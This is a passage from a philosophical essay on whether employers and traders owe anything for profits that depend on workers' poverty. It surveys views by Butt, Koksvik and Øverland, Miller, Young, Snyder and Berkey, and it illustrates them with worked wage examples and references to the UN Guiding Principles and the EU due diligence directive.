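The son at home doesn't necessarily have to make the largest sacrifice. The exacting son got the money, so he may have to pay more. But the son at home, unlike his brother, has to admit what he and his father did together and help his father put it right.

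Kutz's looser test might count the exacting son as acting with his father too, since both aimed to free up money for him. Malmqvist and Szigeti accept that where the line falls depends on which theory of joint action we choose, but they think someone who intends the whole arrangement should still be held responsible for it in a different way from someone who doesn't.

They also concede that the three sons look much more alike structurally, since all of them stand above the woman in the same social hierarchy. This matters to philosophers who focus on that hierarchy, such as McKeown in *Sweatshop Labour as Global Structural Exploitation*. But the sons' different conduct is still relevant to what we can ask each of them to do.

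### Brands, governments and shoppers

In *Exploitation and Remedial Duties*, Malmqvist and Szigeti apply the same categories to a clothing factory in an area where drought has destroyed the crops. A multinational retailer buys the clothes and gives the factory technical, managerial and legal support. It knows about the wages and conditions but chooses not to look into them closely. The government gives the industry tax breaks and often fails to enforce its labour laws. Shoppers in rich countries get cheaper clothes.

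Malmqvist and Szigeti classify the retailer as a collaborator, like the son at home, and the government as a knowing contributor. The retailer and the factory owner should therefore improve conditions together. The owner might install safety equipment and rewrite contracts while the retailer supplies money and advice. If the owner refuses, the retailer should use its bargaining power, and if the retailer won't pay its part, the owner may have to look for funding elsewhere. Sharing the cost helps the workshop owner, who is least able to bear it and would go out of business by paying fair wages alone.

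Shoppers are harder to classify. They may be innocent beneficiaries, or they may knowingly contribute if they realise that demand for cheap clothes encourages low wages. Lawford-Smith's *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* argues that they are complicit, though not the main wrongdoers. Lawford-Smith thinks an objection to Kutz's account makes a rival account by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin more suitable. But Lepora and Goodin require an accomplice to make a causal contribution, and it is hard to see what buying one shirt contributes. The reply about risk may help here, since there is a small chance that a purchase leads the shop to order another batch.

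The categories could also give firms a bad incentive. Malmqvist and Szigeti say that some supply chains are too complex for a multinational to collaborate with the factories, so it may count as a contributor instead. A retailer that helps its suppliers and visits their factories would then be jointly responsible for exploiting the workers, while a rival that buys the same shirts through a chain of agents would not. A contributor's duty need not be lighter, so the rival could still owe the workers as much money. But it would have no duty to work with the factory owner on repairs, and the first retailer is probably better able to find out what needs repairing.

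## Must the trader give up the profit that depends on poverty?

The fortunate son did nothing wrong, but he arguably owes his father's cleaner something once he learns where his money came from. If people can owe something simply because they gained from a wrong, an employer in a town where powerful families seized the workshops may owe part of its profit to the people who lost them. This could be true even if the employer does nothing to keep those families in power. Some philosophers go further and think an employer must give up profit that depends on poverty even when nobody is to blame for the poverty.

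### An unexpected harvest

In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Butt imagines four people who farm separate quarters of an island. Only one plant grows there, and each person needs 200 kilos of its root a year to live. A works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, while B, C and D work five hours a day and grow just enough. One year D secretly diverts an underground river, hoping to take B's and C's water. The plan goes wrong, and the water from C's and D's land goes to B. C and D are both ruined, and D dies.

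| | Usual harvest (kilos) | Harvest after D diverts the river (kilos) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 700 |
| B | 200 | 400 |
| C | 200 | 0 |
| D | 200 | 0 |

C will starve unless somebody gives her 200 kilos. A can spare 500 kilos and B only 200, so if the duty to help fell on whoever could spare the most, A would have to help. Butt thinks that B should help instead, because B did nothing to earn the extra 200 kilos and has them only because C lost hers.

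Butt argues that we can't sincerely condemn an unjust act while refusing to undo its effects because they suit us. "The refusal undermines the condemnation", he writes. Suppose an enemy of the family tampers with a couple's will, so that a stranger inherits the estate instead of their child. On Butt's argument, the stranger can't sincerely condemn the tampering while keeping the estate, even if she says she is very sorry and wishes it had never happened.

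The duty to give up such a profit has limits. Robert Fullinwider describes a man whose neighbour pays a company to repave the neighbour's driveway. An enemy of the neighbour switches the instructions, and the workers pave the man's driveway instead. Fullinwider thinks the man owes his neighbour nothing. Butt replies that this seems right only because we imagine him having to pay the full price. If the job cost £500 and the man would gladly have paid £200 for it, he can give his neighbour £200 and be no worse off than if the workers had never come. Butt thinks that innocent beneficiaries don't have to pay more than the benefit is worth to them, and that they may owe nothing if the wrongdoer pays. But if they keep the benefit when nobody else is likely to compensate the victim, they become wrongdoers themselves and may then owe more.

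Employers have fewer excuses than the man with the driveway, who had no say in what happened. They choose where to open a factory, and Fullinwider accepts that people who knowingly and willingly profit from a wrong may have to bear some of its cost. Employers also gain money, so it is clear what the gain is worth to them.

### A stolen car and a chance meeting

Barry and Wiens (2014), in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, doubt that benefiting itself creates the duty. They start with one of the strongest cases for that idea, in which Bill steals John's car and disappears after giving it to Susan, who knows nothing about the theft. Susan clearly has to give the car back, but the fact that it is John's could be enough to explain why.

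In other cases, people benefit from a wrong without getting anything that belongs to the victim. A man runs into a café to escape a terrorist's bomb and meets a woman with whom he builds a profitable business. It would be strange to say that they owe a share of the profits to the people the bomb injured.

The hardest case about trade for Butt's view is a variation on the theft example. Bill steals John's car and disappears with it. John needs another one, so he answers Susan's advertisement and buys hers. Susan made the sale because of a crime, yet she doesn't seem to owe John anything except the car he paid for.

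Barry and Wiens conclude that innocent beneficiaries owe the victim something only if keeping the benefit prolongs the wrong. They can prolong it either by holding on to something the victim has a claim to or by keeping a benefit that came through an unfair rule or practice. For example, when a law firm holds back its female staff, the men it promotes owe those women something, even if no particular woman can say she would have got the job.

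By this standard, an employer who bought the woman's stolen looms owes her for them. The neighbour whose cleaner can't take other work because of a visa may owe the cleaner something too, since the neighbour got her through an unfair rule. But an employer who finds cheap workers in a town where other people seized the workshops looks more like Susan selling her car.

Norbert Anwander's *Contributing and Benefiting* (2005) raised a similar doubt about Pogge's claim that the rich violate a duty by profiting from unjust global rules. Anwander thinks that people who profit from unjust rules have usually also helped to keep them in place, and that this contribution is what they do wrong. In his view, benefiting does not itself harm anyone, though it may create a duty to help. Haydar and Øverland's *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) likewise argues that innocent beneficiaries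 have a strong duty to compensate victims only if other conditions hold.

Another difficulty is that some of the people who gain most from a wrong oppose it. In *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, Unterreiner gives the example of a newspaper that attacks an unjust president and so wins many new readers. It would be odd to make the newspaper hand over its extra revenue. Unterreiner proposes that what people must give up depends partly on why they took the benefit. That would let the newspaper keep its money, but would do little for an employer who came to the town for the cheap labour.

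All these views also leave out poverty caused by bad luck. *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck* describes two people who each live on $10,000 a year, one because somebody wronged her and the other because she was born without marketable talents. A third person has gained $10,000 a year from the wrong. If beneficiaries owe something only to the victims of injustice, all of that money goes to the woman who was wronged, leaving her with $20,000 and the other with $10,000. The paper argues that it would be better for both to have $15,000.

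### The Poverty-Profit Principle

In *Profiting from poverty*, Koksvik and Øverland (2018) argue that a trader must give up any profit that depends on poverty, meaning profit the trader would not have made if certain people had not been poor. This *Poverty-Profit Principle* applies even if no injustice is involved.

To work out how much an employer has to give up, we compare two situations:

- When certain people are poor, an employer who wants the highest possible profit spends *x* on wages, *y* on working conditions and *z* on benefits such as sick pay.
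- If the same people were not poor, the most profitable amounts would be *X*, *Y* and *Z*.

The employer has to hand over (*X* + *Y* + *Z*) − (*x* + *y* + *z*).

Suppose the woman's press has no guard and she gets no sick pay. If nobody in the town were poor, the employer would have to pay at least $6 an hour to fill the job. Applicants would also insist on a guard, which costs 20 cents an hour, and on sick pay, which costs 30 cents.

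| Per hour of work | People in the town are poor | Nobody in the town is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| Working conditions | $0.00 | $0.20 |
| Benefits | $0.00 | $0.30 |
| Total spending | $3.00 | $6.50 |
| Employer's profit on work worth $10 | $7.00 | $3.50 |

On this view, the employer owes each worker $3.50 for every hour she works, or $7,000 over a 2,000-hour year. With 200 workers, that is $1.4 million a year. The employer may keep the other $3.50 an hour, but keeping all $7 is wrong even though the employer did nothing to make anyone poor.

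For Koksvik and Øverland, it doesn't matter whether a thief or lightning made the woman poor, because they compare her wage with what she would earn if she and her neighbours were not poor. Steiner instead compares it with what she would have earned if nobody had violated her rights.

The duty doesn't depend on exploitation either. An employer who pays the fair wage of $5 and fits the guard has answered the complaint about unfair pay, but still makes $1.30 an hour more than they would if the town were prosperous. (The formula compares the most profitable amounts, whatever the employer actually pays. Presumably, though, any extra that a generous employer spends on the workers counts towards the debt.)

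Suppose two employers have the same machines, the same products and equally skilled workers. One has a factory in the woman's town and makes $7 an hour from each worker, while the other has a factory in a prosperous town and makes $3.50. The first employer makes twice as much only because the applicants are poorer, not because of a better idea or a greater risk, so it is hard to see what claim that employer has to the extra $3.50.

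Butt's point about regret also applies. Most employers would say they wish nobody in the town were poor. In that world they would make $3.50 an hour, so the wish seems rather empty if they won't give up what they make above that.

The comparison between the two factories gives a reason to think that the extra money isn't properly the employer's. Our reaction to it may also come partly from a dislike of seeing people profit from misfortune, as the studies of people who bet on natural disasters suggest.

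### Who gets the money?

Koksvik and Øverland argue that the profit should go to the people whose poverty it depends on. These may include many people the employer never hired.

Suppose the woman inherits a fortune and quits. The employer hires one of her neighbours for $3 an hour, and the profit stays the same. If 10,000 people in the town are poor enough to want one of the 200 jobs, 9,800 of them could escape poverty and the employer could still fill every job at $3. The profit therefore depends on the poverty of the group, not on any one person's poverty. A man who has applied five times and never got a job helps to keep the wage at $3, because the employer could hire him in place of a current worker.

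If the employer divided the $1.4 million equally among the 10,000, each would get $140 a year. That is 7 cents an hour for the woman, who would still have a reason to complain that her pay is unfair. The employer could answer her complaint by spending $880,000 of the same money to raise all 200 workers to $5 and fit the guards. That would leave $520,000, or $52 for each of the 10,000.

*Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* calls the usual view about gains from injustice "source sensitive", because on that view a beneficiary owes compensation only to people harmed by the same wrong. Similarly, under the Poverty-Profit Principle, the money goes to people whose poverty made the profit possible, even if there are poorer people elsewhere.

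It may be hard to say who belongs to this group. If the employer could have built the factory in any of 50 equally poor towns, the wage would stay at $3 even if this town became prosperous, because the employer could move. The people in the other 49 towns then seem to have a claim as well. That brings the principle close to Berkey's view that the relevant group is everyone poor enough to take sweatshop work.

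### What would the firm have paid?

Nobody can observe the town as it would be without poverty, and removing poverty would change far more than one wage. If the townspeople had savings and good schools, they might want different jobs or be able to do work worth more than $10 an hour, and the employer might never have come.

Still, firms routinely make rough comparisons like this. A company that moves a factory abroad to save on wages has usually calculated how much it will save, and it could start with that figure. Butt accepts that such duties may be impossible to write into law, but thinks people should still ask themselves honestly how much they have gained.

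The formula also has a problem that better data would not solve. It measures what an employer saves on labour, which may be more than the profit. Suppose the workshop owner who sews shirts for a foreign brand pays $3 for an hour's work that is worth $3.50 to the owner. The profit is 50 cents, but the saving is $3.50, because the same hour would cost $6.50 in a prosperous town. The brand and its customers get the rest of the saving through cheaper shirts. The duty can't sensibly be to give up more profit than there is, so the owner should owe 50 cents at most. Most of the debt would then fall on the brand, whose profit depends on the same people's poverty. It is less clear what shoppers owe, since they save money rather than make a profit.

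The principle may also condemn too much. In one of Unterreiner's examples, an armed robbery delays a woman's train, so she has time to buy a lottery ticket and wins $1 million. She would not have won without the robbery, but nobody would call her prize the proceeds of crime. Plenty of respectable income depends on poverty in a similarly loose way, such as the fees of a consultant who advises aid agencies.

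A defender could say that the principle concerns the terms of a trade, not whether it happens. The employer buys the same work in both situations and gets it for less because people are poor, while the consultant charges the normal rate. This would also excuse Susan, who sold her car at the normal price. But some trades happen only because the terms are bad. If the workshop would close in a prosperous town, there is no wage there to compare with the $3, and the defender has to decide whether the owner is more like the employer or the consultant.

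### Firms that stay away

A firm that considered the woman's town and built elsewhere makes no profit from the town's poverty, so it has nothing to give up. It seems unfair that the one firm that gave the townspeople jobs is also the only one that owes them money.

One reply is that the principle covers only one kind of debt. Rich firms may all have a duty to help poor people, and the employer would then owe the $3.50 on top of that. Under the principle, any wrong the employer does is also in keeping the money afterwards, not in hiring the woman. This doesn't fully answer the nonworseness claim, because hiring her and keeping the money is still better for her than not hiring her.

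The more serious, practical worry is that a firm following the principle has no reason to come to a poor town for its cheap labour, since it makes only as much there as it would if nobody there were poor. The employer might be able to make $4 an hour from each worker in a richer town with better roads.

| What the employer must hand over per hour | Profit in the woman's town | Profit in the richer town | Where the employer builds |
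|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $7.00 | $4.00 | The woman's town |
| $3.50 | $3.50 | $4.00 | The richer town |
| $2.50 | $4.50 | $4.00 | The woman's town |

If the employer has to hand over the full $3.50, the woman is back to $2 an hour and her neighbours get nothing.

People who work on poverty have a similar disagreement about businesses that sell to the poor. The economist Muhammad Yunus, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on small loans, holds that "Poverty should be eradicated, not seen as a money-making opportunity", and that investors in businesses serving the poor should only get their money back. Polak, in *Is it Immoral to Earn Attractive Profits from Poor Customers?*, replies that this amounts to asking investors for a large interest-free loan. A factory costs a lot to build, and few people will lend on those terms.

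A defender of the principle can say that the employer is free to build in the woman's town and accept $3.50, so "I would leave if I had to pay" describes the employer's own choice. It is no better an excuse than the one Layla gives when she says she would hire Adam only for a very large return. This is a fair answer to an employer who asks what they ought to do, but it is less useful to a government considering collecting the money as a tax, because the taxed employer will build in the richer town whether or not the excuse is good.

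The government would do better to ask for $2.50, as in the last row of the table. The employer would still come and hand over $1 million a year. But every firm has a reason to exaggerate how much it could make elsewhere, and the government may find its claims hard to check.

### Corn for Dunkirk

High prices can help people in need by attracting more of what they lack. Locke's merchant sold his corn for 20 shillings a bushel in hungry Dunkirk and 5 in Ostend. Suppose each bushel cost him 6 shillings to buy and ship. He would have made 14 shillings a bushel in Dunkirk and lost one in Ostend. If he had to give back the 15 shillings a bushel that the famine added to the price, he would have lost a shilling a bushel in both towns, and he might not send corn next time.

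The merchant's profit depends on hunger rather than poverty. If the people of Dunkirk had been richer, the price would probably have been even higher. So the Poverty-Profit Principle doesn't obviously apply to the merchant, or to the seller of the £5,000 anchor. But the reasons for the principle seem to apply to other kinds of need too, and cheap labour can attract employers much as expensive corn attracts ships. If enough factories opened in the woman's town, they would have to compete for workers, and wages would rise.

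The merchant can reasonably keep enough to cover his costs, his losses in other ports and the risk of the voyage. An employer can make the same case for some of the $7, since opening a factory in a poor town is risky too. Neither has a good case for keeping more than it takes to bring them there, unless the extra profit attracts others. In Dunkirk it would probably attract more ships, and each one would bring the price down. But no rival has come to offer the woman $4 an hour, even though her employer makes $7 an hour from her.

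## Who should end the poverty, and does the trader owe more than others?

The woman's town would still be poor even if the employer handed over all the profit that depends on poverty. Raising 10,000 people from $2 an hour to $5 would cost $60 million a year. Under the Poverty-Profit Principle, the employer would owe $1.4 million, and it makes only $2.8 million in total from the 200 workers. Most of the money, or whatever else would end the poverty, has to come from others.

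The families who seized the workshops made the town poor. The government could force them to give the workshops back, and many rich people and firms elsewhere could help. But the employer deals with the townspeople every day, and so might owe them more than a stranger does.

### Five connections to the poverty

David Miller holds that people do not share equally in remedial responsibility, the duty to put a bad situation right. *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (Iwaki 2024) contrasts his approach with *reparatory* reasoning, under which those who caused or gained from a wrong must pay in proportion. An employer who gained $1.4 million would then owe $1.4 million and no more. Miller starts from the deprivation instead, so the total owed is $60 million and we have to work out who should share it.

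Several connections can single somebody out. Collins (2016), in *Distributing states' duties*, defines them roughly as follows:

- *Causing*: they contributed to the situation, whether or not they could have known.
- *Being at fault*: they are to blame for it.
- *Benefiting*: they gain from the other person being in it.
- *Being able*: they are especially capable of putting it right.
- *Belonging to the same community*: they share a tie with the person, such as citizenship.

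Collins also lists *outcome responsibility*, which falls between causing an outcome and being at fault for it. If a government builds a road that brings cheap cloth to the town, and the weavers lose their customers, we can attribute their loss to the government without blaming it.

Miller developed his theory for nations, but the connections it describes can also apply to firms. Suppose the police stood by while the families seized the workshops, and the employer arrived later.

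| Connection | The families | The government | The employer | A rich firm that stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causing the poverty | Yes | In part | No | No |
| Being at fault for it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Benefiting from it | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Being able to relieve it | Yes | Yes, unless it is very poor itself | A little | A little |
| Same community | Yes | Yes | Only if local | No |

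The employer has at least one more connection to the poverty than the firm that stayed away. This is some reason to ask more of the employer, but a weaker one than those that apply to the families and the government. If the employer lobbied to let the families keep the workshops, it would have further connections, because it would be helping to cause the poverty and would be at fault for it.

We can't settle the question by counting connections, though, because some matter more than others. *The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian, 2019) quotes Miller's remark that the ability to help mixes how effective a person's help would be with how much they would lose by giving it. The strongest swimmer on a beach has the best chance of saving a drowning child, but may have a weak heart that makes the rescue dangerous. The employer knows the town and could spend money there well, while a much larger firm abroad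 could more easily afford to help.

Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that Miller's theory may assign the duty to relieve suffering to somebody other than the states that caused it and are to blame for it. If the families had fled abroad with their money, for instance, the duty might fall on whoever was able to help. That seems right for deciding who should feed people now, but whoever helps should be able to claim the cost back from the families if anyone catches them.

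### When everybody could help

Having many possible helpers can make help less likely. Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, describes research on people who collapse in the street. The more passers-by there are, the less likely any of them is to step in, partly because no one in particular would be responsible if the person died. A police officer could solve the problem by giving people tasks, as could a shared rule that picks out one person to take the lead.

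Miller gives the first duty to protect basic rights to a person's own state. If the state can't or won't do it, the duty passes to outsiders, but no international authority decides which of them must act. Rules that people might accept, such as choosing the nearest country, the former colonial power or the one with the right expertise, can lead to different choices. The countries chosen may also refuse if the burden is unreasonable. Miller therefore expects a "protection gap", in which some people have a claim to protection that nobody in particular has to meet.

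He is writing mainly about disasters such as famines and massacres, but the poor in the woman's town are in a similar position. Thousands of firms could help them, and each can say that the others should do it. A rule that whoever trades with the poor should take the lead would at least identify someone, and the employer is already there and knows who needs what. But the rule would work only if its demands were modest. If it made the employer pay to help the whole town, other firms would have a good reason to stay away.

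Iwaki thinks we can't work out how much each affluent person contributes to the economic system that keeps people poor, or how much each gains from it. Each person's ability to help is easier to measure. Iwaki suggests that people could agree in worldwide democratic forums to share the work of ending poverty mainly by ability, while recognising that the affluent also have a stronger reason to do it because they are involved in the problem.

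### Young's answer to the shopper

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a theory of responsibility for cases that involve a great many people. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) starts with campaigners who handed out leaflets outside clothes shops, telling customers that sweatshop workers had made the clothes. Many customers and retailers thought it absurd to hold them responsible for factories on the other side of the world.

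The supply chains are long. In one of Young's examples, the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer. The importer passed the orders to an exporter in the Philippines, which hired a local contractor, and the contractor divided the work among small factories and people sewing at home. The retailer had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Wages often made up less than 6 percent of a garment's price in the shop, or under $1.80 on a $30 shirt.

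Young considers such chains a case of structural injustice, because people who mostly follow normal rules together keep large numbers of workers poor. Under her *social connection model*, everyone whose actions contribute to this process shares responsibility for changing it.

Young contrasts this with the *liability model*, under which we find whoever caused a harm and hold them to account. She keeps it for people who do wrong directly, such as a factory owner who locks the fire exits. But she thinks blame is a poor guide to structural injustice, because we usually can't trace a particular worker's poverty to a particular shopper. Singling out one culprit also tends to excuse everyone else, and people who feel accused often put their energy into defending themselves. The responsibility she proposes is forward-looking, and people meet it by joining with others to change the rules, for example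 by campaigning for enforceable labour standards.

Since nobody can work on every injustice, Young offers four guides for sharing out the work:

- *Power*: people and organisations should concentrate on the injustices they can most influence. A large clothing brand can change its suppliers' conditions far more than one customer can.
- *Privilege*: those who gain most from the current arrangement should do more, partly because they can best afford to.
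- *Interest*: people who would benefit from change have a reason to work for it, including the workers themselves.
- *Collective ability*: groups that already know how to act together, such as unions, churches and student societies, should use that advantage.

By these guides, the woman's employer should do more than an average shopper but less than a big brand. The woman has some responsibility too, perhaps to join a union. Young doesn't blame her for her poverty, but campaigns that ignore what workers want often go wrong.

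### Does anyone ever run out of excuses?

In the foreword to Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that Young lets people off too easily. Nussbaum thinks people who fail in a responsibility they had should be open to blame for it. Suppose a brand could have campaigned for better factory laws last year and did nothing. If responsibility is only forward-looking, the brand has the same task each year but can never be blamed for the years it did nothing.

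*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* makes a related objection about politics. It argues that Young's model usefully directs Americans towards abolishing the military system that makes unjust wars possible, but understates their collective blame for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war.

Young and Nussbaum can each be partly right. Someone who buys a shirt made in a poor town, or opens a factory there, isn't to blame for the town's poverty. But someone who profits from that poverty for ten years while ignoring it is to blame for the neglect.

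Maeve McKeown develops Young's theory by looking more closely at who has power. In *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), she distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice. It is *pure* when nobody is in a position to change it, *avoidable* when powerful agents could change it but don't, and *deliberate* when they maintain it because they benefit from it. McKeown thinks the powerful are morally responsible and blameworthy in the avoidable and deliberate cases, while ordinary people have the forward-looking responsibility that Young described.

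This is an improvement because it stops a company with 50,000 suppliers from shifting its responsibility onto the shopper who bought one shirt. If the families could return the workshops and choose not to, the poverty in the woman's town is at least partly deliberate. Her employer has much less power than the families, but more than she has. McKeown's *Individuals as Agents of Justice* argues that ordinary people shouldn't leave justice to the state and should take part in global civil society, meaning the campaigns and organisations that work across borders.

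In *Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation*, Brian Berkey raises two further problems for Young. He asks why only local owners and managers should be directly responsible for conditions, when the multinationals that buy from them can often do more. He also doubts that political work avoids the pressure of competition, since a workshop owner who can't afford to spend $50,000 a year on higher wages can't afford to spend it on a campaign either.

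The point about multinationals seems right, but workshops could share the cost of campaigning. If one workshop raises its wages, its rivals can undercut it every year. A law that raises everyone's wages would remove that disadvantage, and 100 workshops could campaign for it at $500 each. So the employer might owe the woman's neighbours some political effort even when paying them all is impossible.

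### A duty to one's own workers

Young's model spreads responsibility widely. Snyder (2008), in *Needs Exploitation*, explains how it might become concentrated on one employer.

Most people accept that we should do something for those who can't meet their basic needs. Philosophers call this the duty of *beneficence*. They consider it an *imperfect* duty because it leaves us free to choose whom to help, when and how. Snyder argues that it becomes a *perfect* duty, owed to particular people, when we enter into a relationship with them and use their work. In his example, Bill is a billionaire whose factory workers earn very little because so many people want the jobs. Bill can't excuse himself by giving to charity elsewhere, because he knows these workers, lives in luxury on what they make, and puts his own luxuries ahead of their basic needs.

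So employers must give up as much of their gain as they reasonably can until their workers can live decently. Several things limit the duty:

- It depends on how far the worker relies on the employer. Snyder doesn't think he owes health insurance and a pension to a neighbourhood child who washes his car, and an employer owes less where the state already meets people's needs.
- Employers may keep enough to live well, though not in luxury.
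- They don't have to pay so much that they go out of business.

He illustrates the last limit with Debbie, who makes cheap goods at a tiny profit and would have to close if she raised wages. She may pay the going rate but should look for cheaper ways to help. Levi Strauss, for example, gave workers subsidised food, which improved their diet more than a wage rise costing the same would have. Debbie should also press for laws that would make her rivals pay more.

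Suppose basic needs in the woman's town cost $4 an hour. Her employer could pay that and still make $6, so Snyder would require it, at a cost of $400,000 a year for all 200 workers. The duty he describes would not require raising her wage from $4 to the fair $5. It also does not cover the 9,800 people the employer didn't hire, to whom the employer owes only ordinary, open-ended help.

The focus on luxury means that the same wage could be exploitation if one person owns the factory but not if many people do. One rich owner could live very comfortably on the factory's annual profit of $2.8 million, but 10,000 small shareholders would get $280 each, and few of them live in luxury. Snyder replies that large companies usually have directors and major shareholders who do live in luxury, and that the other shareholders may still have political duties of the kind Young describes. Still, it would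 be hard to explain to the woman why her claim depends on how many people own the firm.

A duty based on need also makes workers with children more expensive. An employer could meet it cheaply by hiring only people without dependants, who may need the work least. Snyder sees this problem and compares it to avoiding the poor altogether.

### Why ask the one who is already helping?

Berkey's objection to duties that begin with hiring also applies to Snyder's view. On that view, the woman's employer must do more for her, apparently because it has already helped her, while a firm that never hires the poor has no such duty. Berkey thinks other rich firms with similar means have the same obligations as the employer.

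He also asks whether hiring someone creates a duty to keep them on. If it does, it would be wrong for a firm with fairly well-off workers to replace them with much poorer people, even if the poorer people would do the job better. If it doesn't, then, as before, a company can stop doing wrong by sacking its sweatshop workers and hiring Americans. Neither result seems to come from concern for the poor.

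Snyder answers part of this question by comparing three employers who could all pay a living wage. Quinton invests elsewhere, Ricardo pays just above subsistence and Samir pays a living wage. Only Ricardo exploits anyone. But if Quinton stayed away out of racial prejudice and Ricardo sincerely wanted to create jobs, Quinton's attitude may well be worse. Avoiding exploitation doesn't show that someone has met the general duty to help.

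Helping someone can sometimes create further duties. If a passer-by stops to help a man who has collapsed and everyone else walks on as a result, she can't leave halfway through, because her help has changed what other people will do for him. An employer may be in this position if the woman gave up her land to take the job, or if the government stopped her food aid because she now has a wage. Otherwise the comparison is weaker, and Snyder's argument rests on the employer profiting from her work while she goes without.

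That fact gives her a claim to better pay, but it doesn't make her employer mainly responsible for the town's poverty. The firm that stayed away owes her no wage, but if it is just as rich, it may owe the town as much help as her employer does.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

International standards for business divide the question in a similar way. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not binding law. They give states a duty to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. Companies have to obey the law and *respect* human rights, which mainly means not damaging them. What a company should do about a harm depends on its connection to it:

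| Connection | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A factory runs a press without a guard, and a worker loses her hand | Stop, and provide a remedy |
| It contributes to the harm | A brand changes an order at the last minute without moving the deadline, so the factory breaks the rules on working hours | Stop contributing, press the factory to change, and help to provide a remedy |
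| The harm is directly linked to its products through a business partner | A supplier breaks its contract and gives a brand's embroidery to children working at home | Press the supplier to change; it may help with a remedy but doesn't have to |

The unguarded press is easy to classify under the Principles. The woman's poverty is harder, because the employer neither caused nor contributed to it, and she was poor before any business relationship existed. The low wage is harder still. The UN human rights office's guide to the Principles says that a company has an adverse impact when it removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy her rights. By that test, a job that raises her income from $2 to $3 seems to have no adverse impact. Some scholars nevertheless argue that a company fails to respect human rights if its suppliers pay too little for a decent living. They compare her wage with what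 she has a right to rather than with her previous income.

The European Union has made some of this binding through its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, which requires large companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their own operations and supply chains, and to act on what they find. A company that causes a harm, alone or jointly with others, must provide a remedy. If only its business partner caused the harm, providing a remedy is voluntary. The remedy should bring people as close as possible to where they would have been without the harm. The directive also protects workers' right to a living wage, which makes it easier to treat very low pay as a harm in itself.

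Amendments adopted in 2026 cut the number of companies it covers. An EU company must now have more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and the rules apply from July 2029. The amendments also removed the EU-wide rule on when victims can sue, so victims must rely on national law. The woman's employer has 200 workers, far too few to be covered. A brand that buys the factory's clothes might be large enough, and would then have to check what happens there.

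None of these rules requires a company to end poverty it did not create, or to do anything for neighbours whom nobody hired.

### Rights without enough duties

In *Exploitation, Human Rights, and Corporate Obligations*, Berkey thinks this leaves a gap in the system. Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone has a right to work, fair pay and an adequate standard of living. In March 2024, the World Bank estimated that 689 million people were living on less than $2.15 a day, and about 3.6 billion on less than $6.85.

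Berkey argues that a right means little unless somebody has duties that would fulfil it. He imagines three people on a desert island, with a ship due in two weeks. Two have enough food to stay healthy for three weeks, and the third has enough for one week. If the third has a right to survive, the other two must have a duty to share. In the same way, if everyone has a right to a decent job, the combined duties of states and companies must be enough to provide one.

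A company whose only duty is to respect rights can meet it by never hiring the poor. The woman would then earn $2 an hour instead of $3, further from a decent living. Berkey doesn't think governments alone can close the gap. If one country raises its minimum wage, firms can move to another. If all countries raised theirs together, firms could still hire mainly in rich countries or hire fewer people. Governments could order companies to take on workers, but Berkey thinks doing this on the scale needed would be unjustly coercive.

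He concludes that companies must help lift people out of poverty. He suggests that they should employ very poor people if they can do so without excessive cost. They should offer decent terms, or the best they can afford, instead of the least that people will accept. A company that won't hire poor people itself might still choose a slightly more expensive policy that leads another firm to hire them on good terms.

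This would make the firm that stayed away share the burden, unlike Snyder's view. But it may not pass Berkey's own test. The duties he proposes would reduce the shortage of decent jobs, but they stop where costs become too high or a company can't compete, so every company could do its part and millions of people could still have no decent job.

He also moves quickly past the possibility of taxing companies and giving people money, which governments can do even though they can't guarantee everyone a job at a decent wage. A poor government may not be able to raise enough, and then the duty passes to outsiders, as Miller argues about basic rights. Cash wouldn't fulfil the right to work, but it could secure an adequate standard of living. Rich governments could raise the $60 million a year for the woman's town from all large companies, including those that have never done business there.

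## Who answers for what happens if the trade is stopped?

A government that can't find $60 million for the woman's town might forbid jobs like hers instead, which is cheaper. If it does and the factory closes, she goes back to $2 an hour and loses $2,000 a year, and the 200 workers together lose $400,000 a year. Shoppers abroad could cause the same losses by refusing to buy the factory's shirts.

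The people who wanted the factory closed would probably say they were acting for the workers. But the workers are poorer because it closed, and somebody may have to answer for that.

### Taking the job away

If the government had never banned the job, the woman would still be earning $3. So the government gave rise to her loss, whereas the employer did not give rise to her poverty. Barry and Øverland would probably call this enabling harm, as they do with tariffs, because the government removed something that was limiting her poverty.

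By contrast, a shopper who stops buying the shirts only allows the harm, on McMahan's account. The woman's job depended on the shopper's purchases, but the shopper provided that protection and had to renew it each time. The organisers of a boycott do more, because they also persuade thousands of others to stop buying, and Hart and Honoré hold that persuasion does not break the causal chain between the persuader and the harm that follows.

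Suppose the government sets a minimum wage of $5 an hour instead of banning the job. The employer could pay it and still make $5 an hour from each worker, a dollar more than in the richer town with better roads. If they close the factory anyway, they do so freely and bear most of the blame for the lost jobs. The workshop owner who makes 50 cents an hour from each worker can't pay $5 and has no acceptable alternative to closing. Responsibility for those lost jobs goes back to the government, which could have foreseen them.

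Although nobody should have offered the $3 job on those terms, the government left the woman worse off by banning it. Her complaint was that the job paid $2 an hour too little, and without it she is $3 short of a fair wage. The unfairness mainly weakens the employer's complaint about the ban. An employer who made $2.8 million a year by underpaying people has little ground for demanding compensation, but the workers have strong grounds.

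### The case for leaving the job alone

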